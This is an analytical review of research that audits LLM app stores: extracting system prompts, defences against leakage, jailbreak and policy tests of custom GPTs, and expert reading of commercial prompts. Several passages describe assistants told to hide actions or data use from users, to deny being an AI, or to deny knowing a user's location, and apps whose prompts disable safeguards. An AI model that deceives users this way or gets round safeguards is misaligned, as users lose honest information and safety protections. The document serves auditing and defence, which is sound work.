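### Why a store-wide scan recovered only 3.46%

The success rates cover only apps that researchers questioned, while coverage counts every app in the store:

coverage = share of apps questioned × success rate

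If Hou and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time, as Su and colleagues did, they questioned about 25,000 GPTs, or 3.8% of their collection. At a 98.8% success rate, they questioned about 23,200. Either way, they never questioned most of the GPTs that have no instructions in their data. They had restricted their interactions to stay within OpenAI's usage policies. Su and colleagues tested only a sample, citing time and technical constraints.

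Collecting store listings is much faster than holding conversations with the apps. Su and colleagues note that GPTs are not available through OpenAI's API, which lets programs use its models. The researchers who tested 10,000 GPTs therefore wrote a program that opened each one in a web browser, typed a request and saved the reply. This and their other tests took four months. At that pace, testing the 663,119 GPTs in Hou and colleagues' collection would take about 22 years. Using more accounts and computers would shorten that, if the platform allowed it.

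Checking the results adds to the work. Yang and colleagues submitted each request ten times, so even one request per GPT would require about 6.6 million messages across Hou and colleagues' collection. If the share of difficult apps matched that in the 10,000-GPT study, someone would have to write requests by hand for about 21,500 GPTs. An auditor needs a complete scan only to find every problematic app, and could question a random sample to estimate how common a problem is.

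### What an auditor gains from the text

With both the instructions and the action schemas, the 10,000-GPT study could compare the data an app sends out with its intended function. It captured the schemas of 1,568 GPTs from browser traffic and used Llama3-8B to sort the data into personal identifiers, conversation content, financial information and health information. The largest group, 738 GPTs, sent out conversation content such as users' questions.

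For 1,293 GPTs, the researchers then gave the model the instructions and the list of collected data, and asked it what each action was for and whether the action needed each item. The model flagged 18 GPTs, and the researchers checked these by using the apps themselves. The model was wrong about four. The researchers could not reach the services of another four, and they excluded one that required users to sign up. They confirmed unnecessary collection in eight, although these exclusions leave nine.

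The clearest case of unnecessary data collection is an app that creates online résumés. It asked users to choose a password, but the outside service generated its own, so the app had no use for the one it collected. People often reuse passwords, so collecting one needlessly is more serious than collecting an unneeded postcode. Other cases are debatable. The researchers object to an email-writing app that sends the user's own address to an outside server, but the recipient may need that address to reply. In three of the eight apps, the email address was optional. Auditors who have the instructions can ask whether an app needs the data, but people can still disagree about the answer.

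Eight apps out of 1,293 is 0.6%. Hou and colleagues said that far more, 29.27% of actions, "over-collect", but their figure concerned undeclared rather than unneeded data. The 0.6% is also closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the researchers report manual checks only for the 18 flagged apps and do not know how many cases the model missed.

Recovered prompts also expose security mistakes that store records would not show. Yang and colleagues found access keys, private service addresses or similar secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts (about 17 apps). One popular travel-planning app's instructions contained a key for the mapping service Amap, which anyone who extracted the prompt could have used at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported it. Another 4.7% of the prompts contained material from the app's knowledge base.

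A recovered prompt can also help an auditor find an app's tools and knowledge files. Wu, Wu and Zheng used the prompts to identify these, then asked the apps for details. This worked for all 40 custom tools and all 24 files, though the files came from only five GPTs, one of which had 17. Su and colleagues obtained files from only 41.2% of the GPTs they tested. They attribute the failures to a setting that stopped users from running code.

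### Apps that resist questioning

Relying only on direct requests can bias an audit. In the 10,000-GPT study, 2,157 apps had explicit secrecy instructions, and 77.5% of these revealed their prompts when asked directly. The other 485 were the only GPTs in the sample that resisted, so an auditor who stopped there would have missed less than 5% of the sample, all of it protected apps. If developers with something to hide are more likely to add protection, the recovered prompts will make the store look safer than it is.

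Longer secrecy instructions worked better, especially those that included a scripted refusal and examples of forbidden requests, but they were still unreliable. Some apps revealed their instructions when given a request that those instructions specifically prohibited. Su and colleagues found that some apps that resisted their requests appeared to react to individual words such as "list" and "ignore".

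Platforms can build stronger defences than developers. Yang and colleagues' method adds a short trained sequence of numbers after the secrecy instruction, which requires access to the model's internals. On a leakage scale from 1 (lowest) to 10, a secrecy instruction alone gave scores between 4.73 and 6.14 on the three models they tested, and the added sequence reduced them to between 1.40 and 2.06. Ratings of the apps' usefulness fell by less than one point. Preparing the defence took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor, which a large platform could probably afford for its most popular apps.

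More of the prompt leaked past the defence when the researchers simulated an attacker who could compare each reply with the real prompt and keep the closest one. Even then, most of the leaked text was paraphrase. An outside auditor, who does not have the real prompt for comparison, would probably recover less.

Another defence filters messages before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for obvious extraction requests and for patterns across several related questions. Against two automated attacks, it kept the rate of exact leaks to 0–1% and the rate of partial leaks to 1–9%. A filter like this would probably block auditors too, because they also ask related questions repeatedly, both to get past refusals and to check that the answers agree.

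Platforms have reason to adopt such defences. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and offered bounties. OpenAI acknowledged the report without assigning a severity level. In a published policy that Yang and colleagues quote, OpenAI describes model safety issues as a poor fit for a bug bounty because it cannot fix them directly like individual bugs. Platforms may close the extraction routes that researchers report, so the high success rates from 2024 to 2026 may not last.

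### Legal and ethical limits

Yang and colleagues say they followed each platform's terms of service and rate limits, and a legal expert at their institution supervised the work. Their institution has no formal ethics board for this kind of security research, so they used an internal ethics review. A platform may still prohibit extraction that stays within its rate limits, so an auditor would need to check each platform's terms.

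The recovered text may also contain information that an auditor has no reason to hold. Yang and colleagues found developers' names, email addresses, phone numbers or home addresses in 2.9% of the leaked prompts. They kept the material on restricted servers, deleted it after notifying the developers and platforms, and did not publish any prompts word for word. These precautions protect developers but prevent other researchers from checking whether the recovered texts were complete.

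Another problem is that an auditor who rebuilds the app to check a prompt makes the kind of clone that developers fear. The 10,000-GPT study used its copies only for testing and promised never to publish them.

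## Expert reading of the prompts of 88 commercial products

For their AISPA audit, Lin and colleagues took 88 system prompts from six public collections on GitHub and had people check whether each instruction works for or against the person using the product. They did not question any apps themselves. The store scans, by contrast, had looked for harmful words and mismatched descriptions. The 88 prompts belong to products such as ChatGPT, Claude, the coding assistant Cursor and Notion AI, so most of them are far better known than the typical store app.

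### How the readers marked each instruction

The unit of the audit is a passage, usually one sentence, that contains a single instruction. Readers marked it as protective (+1) or problematic (−1) on each of eight dimensions that applied to it. Lin and colleagues link every dimension to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their examples, paraphrased here, come from real prompts:

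| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Never imply having a human body or experiences | Never admit to being an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Never lie or invent things | Drop a mistaken automation without telling the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Use personal data in answers without saying so |
| Safe actions | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume a command worked if the expected output is missing |
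| User agency | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation to new topics unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Allow violent sexual fiction without restrictions |
| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before the request | Refuse to discuss emotional topics or offer support |
| Fairness | Stay polite and neutral | Be willing to say offensive things |

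The readers skipped "core logic", meaning instructions that the product could not work without. A line telling the model to save users' preferences with a memory tool is core logic, but an added clause against saving sensitive data is not. This rule could let a developer exempt an instruction from the audit by how they describe the product's purpose. The travel assistant's line "Recommend our partner chain first" can be audited if the product is a hotel finder, but it counts as core logic if the developer says the product exists to sell the partner's rooms.

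The marking took three rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages and marks, instructed to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and could add passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts met to settle the marks and kept a problematic mark only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues set this higher bar because a wrong accusation could harm a product's reputation.

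The audit provides little evidence of how consistently people recognise a problematic instruction. The reported agreement between annotators, 0.933, comes from a calibration exercise on 20 passages, after which each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts. If those passages resembled the final data, in which 3% of marks are problematic, they probably included one problematic instruction at most. The paper also does not state whether the figure corrects for chance, and two people who mark nearly everything as protective will agree most of the time.

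Another weakness is that the first-round model received the company and product names along with each prompt. An Anthropic model proposed the marks, and Anthropic's products did best in the audit. The human rounds reduce the risk of favouritism, and hiding the names would only have partly helped because many prompts name their product anyway. Repeating the first round with another company's model would have been a simple check, but Lin and colleagues do not report doing this.

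### What they found

Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, and 21 (23.9%) had protective instructions on all eight dimensions. Fourteen of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Thirty-four of the 88 products (38.6%, given as "roughly 40%" in the paper's abstract) had at least one problematic instruction.

The abstract also reports that the audit reviewed 3,249 instructions, but the final data contain 1,818 passages. The paper does not explain the difference, though the larger number may include proposals that people later rejected. The 1,818 passages produced 2,420 marks because some count on several dimensions. Of these marks, 2,346 are protective and 74 are problematic.

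More than 90% of products had protective instructions on truthfulness and on user agency, compared with about 60% on privacy and on unsafe requests. Problems were most common in user agency, affecting 18.2% of products. Many of these were coding assistants and autonomous agents whose prompts instructed the model to carry out planned actions without asking first. Some users want a coding assistant to work this way, so this part of the 40% is more debatable than an instruction to deceive.

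Anthropic averaged 62.3 protective marks and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Amazon followed with 42.0 protective marks and the coding assistant Cline with 39.5. Venice, which offers a lightly restricted chatbot, was the only organisation with more problematic marks (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). GitHub and Cursor had moderate numbers of protective instructions but relatively many problematic ones.

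Protective instructions have become more numerous. The average product had 15.0 in 2024 and 38.4 by the end of 2025. Lin and colleagues describe the trend as running to 2026, but they left that year out of these averages because they had only four products from it. Their comparison of successive chatbots does reach 2026:

| Company | Earliest version | Protective marks | Latest version | Protective marks |
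|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 25 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 83 |
| xAI | Grok-1 | 5 | Grok-4.2 | 21 |

The Anthropic and OpenAI chatbots had almost no problematic marks throughout. Grok had four in its first version and six in its second. The count fell to zero by Grok-4, then rose to two in Grok-4.2.

Across all products, the share with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025, fell to 19% by the third quarter and rose to 29% in the fourth. These percentages come from small groups. If 84 products were spread evenly over five periods, each period would have about 17, so two products could account for the rise at the end of 2025.

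### Instructions to keep quiet

Poke is an assistant that handles email, calendars and automatic alerts. Its prompt includes this instruction for alerts that make no sense: "DO NOT execute it and DO NOT tell the user about it." According to a partial copy of the prompt in Glama's software directory, *Poke_p3.txt*, the reason is that a very small model sets off the alerts and sometimes makes mistakes.

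Suppose a user asks Poke for an alert whenever their landlord writes:

1. An email arrives, and the small model sets off the alert.
2. The main model compares the email with the user's request.
3. If the two don't seem to match, the main model cancels the alert with a tool that sends the user nothing.
4. The user sees no message and assumes that the landlord has not written.

Usually that assumption is right, and the instruction spares the user a pointless message. But if the main model cancels a genuine alert, the user also receives nothing. A tester could send emails that should trigger the alert and count how many did not, but could not tell whether the small model had missed them or the main model had cancelled the alerts. Asking Poke would probably not help, because its prompt also tells the model to maintain "the illusion of being a single, unified entity" and never to reveal its internal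 steps.

Meta AI's prompt in WhatsApp instructed the model to hide its use of personal data. A Reddit user got the model to repeat the prompt, and Tunguz reprinted it in full in *The prompt as PRD*. The model could draw on the user's age, gender, location, interests and saved facts. The prompt included the instruction "You must never share that a user's information is being accessed and used." It also instructed the model to write "if you are interested in" instead of "given your interest in".

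Someone whose listed interests include climbing might ask what to do on Saturday. The model uses that interest and the person's city to reply that there is a good climbing wall nearby, for anyone interested in climbing. The reply looks like a lucky guess. A tester with a new account would see even less, since the model would have few interests or saved facts to use. To detect the practice, the tester would have to ask the same question many times from at least two accounts with different interests and compare the answers.

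Lin and colleagues' quotation leaves out an exception in the full text. The model may tell users what it knows about them if they ask directly. The instruction therefore hides how the data is used more than the fact that Meta has it, and a suspicious user could learn a good deal by asking.

Users sometimes notice concealment when a product contradicts itself. Snapchat's assistant, which is not among the 88 products, denied knowing where a user was and then gave the location of the nearest McDonald's (Kahn and Robison, 2023, *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*). A student recovered its prompt, which supplied the user's city and included the instruction "Do not mention the user's current location unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue." None of the lines quoted in the article tells the model to deny having the information. Someone who read only the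 prompt would have found a fairly mild request for discretion and missed the false statement.

### Where the prompts came from

The GitHub collections include both leaked prompts and prompts that companies had disclosed, and Lin and colleagues do not say how many of the 88 were of each kind. To check that the texts were genuine, they contacted the collections' maintainers, who said that they extract a prompt in several separate chats and check that the results agree. This method could also miss text that is left out in every chat.

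Lin and colleagues also compared copies of the same product's prompt in different collections:

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both copies

Fifty of the 88 prompts had a second copy (the other 38 had none). The overlap was above 70% for 22 prompts and above 90% for 12 of those. The paper later calls this "high overlap", but that describes only the 22, a quarter of the corpus. Even a close match is weak confirmation if one collection copied from another.

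A low overlap does not prove that a text is false. The audit's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection's has 237,000 because it includes full descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained all of the shorter one, the overlap could not exceed 60%. The two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by 26.1%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to different dates and tool settings.

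Official copies would be a better test where they exist. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps in *System prompts* and updates them periodically. Hume, a voice AI company, puts its default prompt on GitHub, according to Hume's *System prompt*. Lin and colleagues do not report comparing their texts with either company's published prompts.

The Hume prompt also shows that a leak can be incomplete. The person who posted it on PromptHub, a prompt-sharing site, says they found more of the text only after hearing that their first version was missing some. The prompt contains the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant", which Lin and colleagues use as their example of concealed identity. Hume uses this default prompt only when a customer has not written one for its own voice app, so the line may be absent from many apps that run on Hume's system.

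A genuine prompt may also never have been used in production. Willison (2025), in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, found a prompt in the installed files of Windsurf, a coding tool, with the claim that the model desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A Windsurf engineer replied that the text was for research and that no production feature used it. Intercepting a prompt while the program runs, as Willison did with Claude Code, gives better evidence that the prompt is in use. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm their copies match the versions now deployed.

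### What the 40% figure covers

The 88 "products" include successive versions of the same chatbot. The paper's appendix lists fewer than 50 product names, and 37 of the 88 entries are versions of just 13 general-purpose chatbots. Grok-1 and Grok-2 count as two products with problematic instructions, although newer versions have replaced both. Three Grok versions account for 12 of the 74 problematic marks. The 38.6% is therefore a share of the prompts collected, old and new, not of the products now on the market.

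The prompts are not a random sample. Lin and colleagues note that the collections probably favour products with easily extracted prompts or technically skilled users. As with recovered store prompts, the worst cases may be the best protected, so the true share could be higher than 38.6%. But collectors may also seek out prompts that will attract attention, which would make the figure too high. The corpus contains no customer service bots, medical assistants or ordinary store apps like the travel assistant, so it offers no estimate for them. A random sample would need companies' cooperation, perhaps through the confidential audits that Lin and colleagues propose.

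The result also depends on which passages the experts counted as problematic. They set aside 29 passages from 15 products as a "gray area", including an instruction in one prompt to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being" and an instruction in another never to suggest ending a conversation. If these passages had counted as problematic, the share of products with problematic passages would have been between 39% and 56%, depending on how many of the 15 were already among the 34.

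### Counting instructions and measuring protection

Average prompt length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 at the end of 2025. Longer prompts have room for more protective instructions, and developers did add some, but the number of protective marks grew more slowly than prompt length. Protective marks per thousand characters therefore fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3.

Lin and colleagues also calculate a balance for each product:

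balance = (protective − problematic) ÷ (protective + problematic)

Venice's averages give a score of −20%. A prompt with the same three problematic marks and 60 protective ones would score about +90%, even if the extra safeguards had nothing to do with the three problems. A warning about harmful commands does not help someone whose personal data the product is secretly using. The score also gives equal weight to instructions of very different value. "NEVER lie or make things up" counts as one protective mark, although a model often cannot tell when it is making something up. An instruction to warn users that others will see their shared data also counts as one, and a tester could easily check whether the model follows it.

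The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) points out that a model's safety training carries over to every product built on it. A coding assistant with no instructions about dangerous requests may still refuse them, so the roughly 40% of products without such instructions are not necessarily unsafe.

Models also disobey instructions that are in their prompts. In *System Prompt Overrides*, an informal test from 2025, models followed an instruction to answer only in French 39% of the time, and only one in four kept a required pair of safety tags around their answers. Newer models may do better, and results for a language rule may not apply to rules about honesty. Lin and colleagues did not run the products, so they cannot say how often the models followed the instructions that received the 2,346 protective marks or the 74 problematic ones.

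Even if a model sometimes ignores a problematic instruction, an auditor can learn what to test by reading it. Someone who has read Poke's prompt knows to send emails that should trigger an alert and check whether one arrives. Few people would think of this test from using the product.

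## Testing applications from outside without their prompts

A tester who has not read an app's system prompt has to base test questions on public information, usually the app's name, description and sample questions. These describe the app's advertised purpose. The tester can then check whether the app also does unrelated tasks or anything its platform prohibits.

### The steps of a test

The travel assistant's description promises the best hotel for any budget. A test of it might go like this:

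1. Choose the app, perhaps because it is popular or because its description contains a certain word.
2. Infer its purpose from the description, which here is finding hotels.
3. Make ordinary requests, such as a cheap room in Lisbon.
4. Make out-of-scope requests, such as a Python program or help with a tax form.
5. Make requests that any app on the platform should refuse, such as an email that tricks people out of their passwords.
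6. Judge whether each reply did the task, refused it or missed the point.
7. Repeat the requests, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time.

The choice of apps to test affects an audit's results. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical GPTs, began with 9,245 apps and discarded 3,012 as irrelevant after a manual review of their names, descriptions and sample questions. Of the remaining 6,233, 85.58% had fewer than 100 conversations. Testing only popular apps therefore leaves out most of the apps in a store, though it covers the ones most people use.

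Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually have a second language model judge them, and the researchers then check a sample of its decisions by hand.

### LLMApp-Eval

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported the broadest test across platforms in *Beyond Jailbreak*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium of February 2026. They built a framework, LLMApp-Eval, and applied it to the 50 most popular apps on each of four platforms: the GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder. One app had disappeared before the test, leaving 199. The selected apps accounted for at least 46% of user activity on each platform.

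Zhang and colleagues argue that the developers of these apps largely have to restrict the base model, because it can already do almost everything. They looked for two ways the restrictions fail. In a "capability upgrade", an app does tasks outside its purpose, and in a "capability jailbreak", it does malicious ones.

A classification model defined each app's purpose by using its description to assign it to one of 20 categories, such as law, weather or shopping. Each category had ten test tasks. Five were sample questions that real apps offer their users. GPT-4o wrote the other five after reading profiles of particular apps, with instructions to go beyond what those apps were for, and people made the final selection. Every app also received ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year.

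The malicious tasks came in a plain version and in adversarial versions worded to get past safeguards. If an app refused, the researchers tried again, and they counted it as safe only if it refused three times.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply addressed the question, whether it was a refusal, and how accurate it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Three volunteers reviewed 300 of these decisions and accepted 283 (94.33%), though seeing the model's decisions may have inclined them to agree. Most errors involved images. The judge could read only text, so it sometimes accepted a written description of a picture in place of the picture.

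| Number of apps that | GPT Store | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| Answered general questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 |
| Did tasks from 15 or more categories | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 |
| Did a malicious task on a plain request | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Did a malicious task, adversarial requests included | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 |

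The paper's text swaps the figures of 33 and 27 for AgentBuilder and Poe, but the total is the same. It also doesn't specify how many of a category's ten tasks an app had to complete, so one may have been enough.

The 144 loosely restricted apps (72.4%) are not necessarily dangerous. A recipe app on the GPT Store that also writes Python does little harm, because its user could ask ChatGPT for the same code. Loose restrictions matter more when someone other than the user pays. In early 2025, the social media app Rednote added a translation feature, and users got it to do unrelated tasks at the company's expense.

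The platform also strongly affects this count. GPTs have web search and image generation switched on by default, so they did far better on weather and image tasks than apps on other platforms. Only 3 of the Coze apps and 14 of the AgentBuilder apps could do weather tasks. The same instructions could therefore produce a "capability upgrade" on one platform and not on another.

Apps that would not answer the general questions rarely did anything else outside their category. One Coze app gave every user an IQ test with the same ten questions. A Poe app generated an image whatever the user typed. Another Coze app answered only messages about self-driving tours. This kind of topic check relies on the model to enforce it, and some apps with one still did unrelated tasks. A fixed sequence of steps restricted apps more reliably, which fits OWASP's advice to enforce important limits outside the model.

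Adversarial requests raised the number of apps that did something malicious to 178 (89.4%). On the GPT Store, 60% of the apps complied with the same adversarial request and no others. This pattern suggests a weakness in the model they shared rather than separate failures by each developer.

The study also examined "capability downgrade", in which misleading input makes an app worse at its own job. The researchers tested six small open models directly, using 2,790 pairs of inputs, such as a résumé with and without misleading text, across 28 scenarios. The misleading version produced wrong answers in 23.94% of cases for the most robust model and 35.59% for the least robust. Apps built on these models may have the same weakness, but the study gives no such figure for the 199 store apps.

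### Why 17 apps complied with plain requests

The 17 apps that carried out malicious tasks on a plain request are the most worrying result, because a user needed no special skill. Zhang and colleagues could not read these apps' instructions, but inferred that some rule in them had unintentionally weakened the model's safeguards. They tested this on their own apps and found that, with an instruction that discouraged refusals, an app could do things that the base model would normally refuse.

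The experiment shows that instructions can have this effect, but not that they did so in the 17 apps. The base model could also be the cause. All 17 apps were on Coze and Poe, which offered models from many companies, and some of those models may refuse less. None of the 99 apps on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder complied, and each of those platforms used only one company's models. A tester could investigate by sending the same requests to each app's base model without instructions, but the paper does not report this comparison for the 17 apps.

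Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. The judge's overall error rate of 5.67% is close to 8.5% (17 of 199 apps), but it probably produced few false positives of this kind, because it found no plain-request failures among the 99 apps on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder.

Thirteen of the 17 were on Coze, where Hou and colleagues could read hardly any instructions. With the instructions, an auditor might have identified the cause in minutes. A developer who wrote "never refuse a question" may only have wanted to stop the app from refusing harmless ones, and would need different advice from a developer who had chosen an unsuitable model.

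### What visible prompts add

Zhang and colleagues also studied prompts that they could read. Of the 22,638 AgentBuilder apps they collected, 11,176 had public prompts. They scored each prompt on how well it described the app's target, process, capabilities and limits. For the limits, GPT-4o mini picked out each sentence about what the app should not do and rated its firmness from 1 (a polite refusal) to 5 (a firm one). The score was the sum:

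limit score = firmness of limit 1 + firmness of limit 2 + … + firmness of limit *n*

By this measure, 43.41% of the prompts set no limits. The share without useful limits is probably higher. In the paper's example, a prompt for a cruise-ticket assistant gets credit for one limit with a firmness of 3, but that limit only tells the app to inform users when tickets have sold out. It would not stop the assistant from doing unrelated tasks, such as writing someone's homework. Adding up the ratings also favours quantity, since six polite limits score 6 and one firm limit scores 5. Three volunteers checked the scores of 100 prompts and accepted 92%.

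Most of these prompts come from apps outside the 199 in the behavioural test, because the most popular apps typically hide their prompts. The results therefore cannot show whether the apps whose prompts set no limits were the ones that did everything asked of them.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that a prompt's wording changes an app's behaviour. The researchers took a public prompt with no restrictions and wrote an improved version with explicit limits, using a well-designed prompt as a model. On each of the four platforms, they built one app with the original prompt and one with the improved version. They repeated the procedure five times.

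The improved version reduced the number of out-of-scope task types that an app would do by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and base model. On AgentBuilder, the number fell from 15 of 21 types to 3:

(15 − 3) ÷ 15 = 80%

The smallest reduction, 5.3%, would match a fall from 19 types to 18, although the paper does not list those counts. The same limits were much less effective on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model available through Poe, than on Baidu's model.

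The researchers improved the prompt by following the design of the better one, which included more than the limits, so clearer wording elsewhere may have contributed to the result. The comparison also started from very few prompts, so the range of 5.3% to 80% may not be typical of what other developers would achieve.

### Using an unverified description as the standard

To test whether apps exceed their purpose, Zhang and colleagues took each app's purpose from its description, and they acknowledge that nobody had verified the descriptions. An inaccurate description can lead the test to flag an app that stays within its purpose or miss one that exceeds it.

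Suppose the travel assistant's instructions also tell it to book restaurants, but the description mentions only hotels. A tester who asks for a table in Lisbon will record an out-of-scope task, although the app did what its developer wanted. If the description promised "help with anything", the tester could not call any harmless request out of scope, even if the model was ignoring instructions to handle only hotels.

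"Book Summary" is a real app whose instructions consist only of the word "hello". It would probably do tasks from most categories, and a tester who couldn't see the prompt would conclude that it had exceeded its limits, even though the developer had never set any.

Mismatches like these are common. Hou and colleagues rated 34.6% of the apps they could check as inconsistent with their descriptions. Many of the mismatches were missing details that would not change an app's category, so that percentage is not an error rate for LLMApp-Eval. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers found that 96% of 200 sampled apps were in the right category, but this does not show that the descriptions matched the instructions.

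A slightly inaccurate description might put an app's scope wrong by one or two categories, which would rarely matter when the threshold is 15. General assistants are a bigger problem because they may be meant to do tasks from 15 categories, but the study assigned every app to a single category. The results for malicious tasks do not have this problem because no description makes such a task acceptable.

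A scope test would also miss the travel assistant's worst fault, steering every customer to the partner chain. The assistant would pass because recommending a hotel is well within its stated purpose.

### Testing against the store's own rules

Testers can judge an application against the platform's policies instead of its description. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested GPTs against three rules from OpenAI's policies, which prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", violations of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They searched the GPT Store with 15 keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", collected 821 GPTs, and completed the test on 782.

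The description still helped to shape the questions. GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote requests that suited it, and the researchers sent five plain ones. GPT-4o then compared every reply with a detailed version of the relevant rule. A GPT had to pass all five times:

compliant = reply 1 acceptable AND reply 2 acceptable AND … AND reply 5 acceptable

By this standard, 459 GPTs (58.7%) broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98.0% in the romantic group, about two-thirds in the academic group and 7.4% in the cybersecurity group. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of keywords, and would have been lower if the search had found more coding assistants. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 58.7% as a lower bound because longer conversations might reveal more violations. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, but not for the whole store, because they searched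 for terms likely to turn up violations.

Requiring five acceptable replies also magnifies the judge's mistakes. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 39 of 40 replies. If 2.5% of acceptable replies wrongly failed, and the errors were independent, the share of fully compliant GPTs that failed would be:

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%

The true figure must have been lower in the cybersecurity group, where only 7.4% failed in total. Some of those failures may still be mistakes.

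Rodriguez and colleagues also prepared indirect requests that used stories or role-play, but left them out of the main test. Three annotators agreed closely on whether replies to plain requests broke the rules, scoring 0.826 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the indirect requests, they scored 0.126. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers agreed much more closely, but they had the easier task of judging whether an app had completed a task, while the annotators had to decide whether a piece of fiction violated a policy.

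The rule on romance is particularly hard to test from outside because it concerns what a GPT is dedicated to, and a test can only show what the GPT will say. An affectionate reply to a user who asked for one is weak evidence of the developer's purpose, and the instructions would be much better evidence.

### How much comes from the base model

Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ChatGPT running GPT-4, without any developer's instructions. They could do this for 688 of the GPTs:

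| | GPT-4 alone complied with the rules | GPT-4 alone broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The custom GPT complied with the rules | 292 | 14 |
| The custom GPT broke a rule | 34 | 348 |

The verdicts matched in 93% of cases, and results with GPT-4o were almost the same. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the base model and that customisation mainly amplifies them.

If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur less than 1% of the time. Customisation therefore seems to have made matters slightly worse overall, by a net 20 GPTs out of 688. Some romantic GPTs also adopted explicit personas or linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, neither of which the base models did.

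However, developers may still be at fault in the 348 cases where both the GPT and the base model broke a rule. Suppose a developer instructs a GPT to write students' essays, and the base model would write them anyway. The comparison attributes the violation to the base model even though the developer asked for it. If OpenAI later made the model stricter, that instruction might start to affect what the GPT does. One widely used GPT in the study wrote a complete university essay even though it advertised only searching and summarising documents, and outsiders could not tell whether its instructions mentioned essays.

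This small effect of customisation is compatible with the 80% reduction in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A carefully written prompt can greatly restrict a model, but many developers do not write one.

### Apps that advertise their misuse

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTracker*, selected apps that already looked suspicious. They collected 755,297 GPTs from the store over about seven months. The system prompt field in each record was empty for anyone except the GPT's builder, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini score the names, descriptions and sample questions for signs of 11 kinds of prohibited use, such as fraud and malware. Two of the researchers reviewed the resulting 3,166 candidates and kept the 2,051 that both considered misused.

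Of these, 1,314 had sample questions, and the researchers tested each GPT with its own questions. This is a clever way to choose requests, since the builder has already indicated what the app is supposed to answer. It is also cautious, because the testers add nothing harmful of their own.

Many of the GPTs did not do what they advertised. In conversations without tool use, the GPTs answered 83.62% of the malware questions, 58.75% of the fraud questions and 46.24% of the hate speech questions. A suspicious description is therefore a good reason to test an app, but it cannot replace the test.

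Shen and colleagues emphasise that GPTs connected to outside services answered more often. For illegal activity, they answered 100% of the time, compared with 77.19% for GPTs without tools. The evidence is weak because only 49 of the 4,579 conversations used outside services alone, and these were spread across several kinds of misuse. For economic harm, such as gambling, the rate was lower with outside services (64.29%) than without tools (77.02%), largely because connections failed.

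One GPT offered the sample question "How can I cross borders without legal permission?" and answered it, while GPT-4o refused. The researchers then recovered the GPT's system prompt and found text designed to disable the model's safeguards. The comparison with GPT-4o had suggested that the instructions were the cause, and the recovered text confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues had no recovered prompts to confirm the cause for their 17 apps.

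The method cannot find GPTs whose public text looks harmless. To catch some of them, Shen and colleagues checked the web domains in the store records and found 50 malicious ones associated with 446 GPTs. They acknowledge that they would still miss a GPT that listed no domain and gave no sign of its purpose. Finding those would require testing every GPT, and they estimate that sending even one message to each would take four to six years. By their own figures, four accounts each sending 40 messages every three hours around the clock could finish in about 1.6 years, but one message per GPT would rarely be enough.

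Small samples also tend to miss rare problems. Su and colleagues found no malicious redirects among their 1,000 GPTs. At the rate that Shen and colleagues found malicious domains, a random sample of 1,000 GPTs would contain fewer than one with such a domain on average. The two teams looked for different things, but finding none in 1,000 is no reason to think that a store of several hundred thousand apps has none.

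Shen and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues each reported GPTs to OpenAI and checked the store two weeks later. OpenAI had removed 1,316 of the 1,804 GPTs in Shen and colleagues' first report. Only seven of the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues reported were gone, and OpenAI had asked Rodriguez and colleagues to submit a separate form for each one. The type of evidence may have made a difference, because a reviewer can confirm a suspicious description at a glance but has to read and possibly repeat a conversation to confirm bad behaviour.

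### Very different rates for the same store

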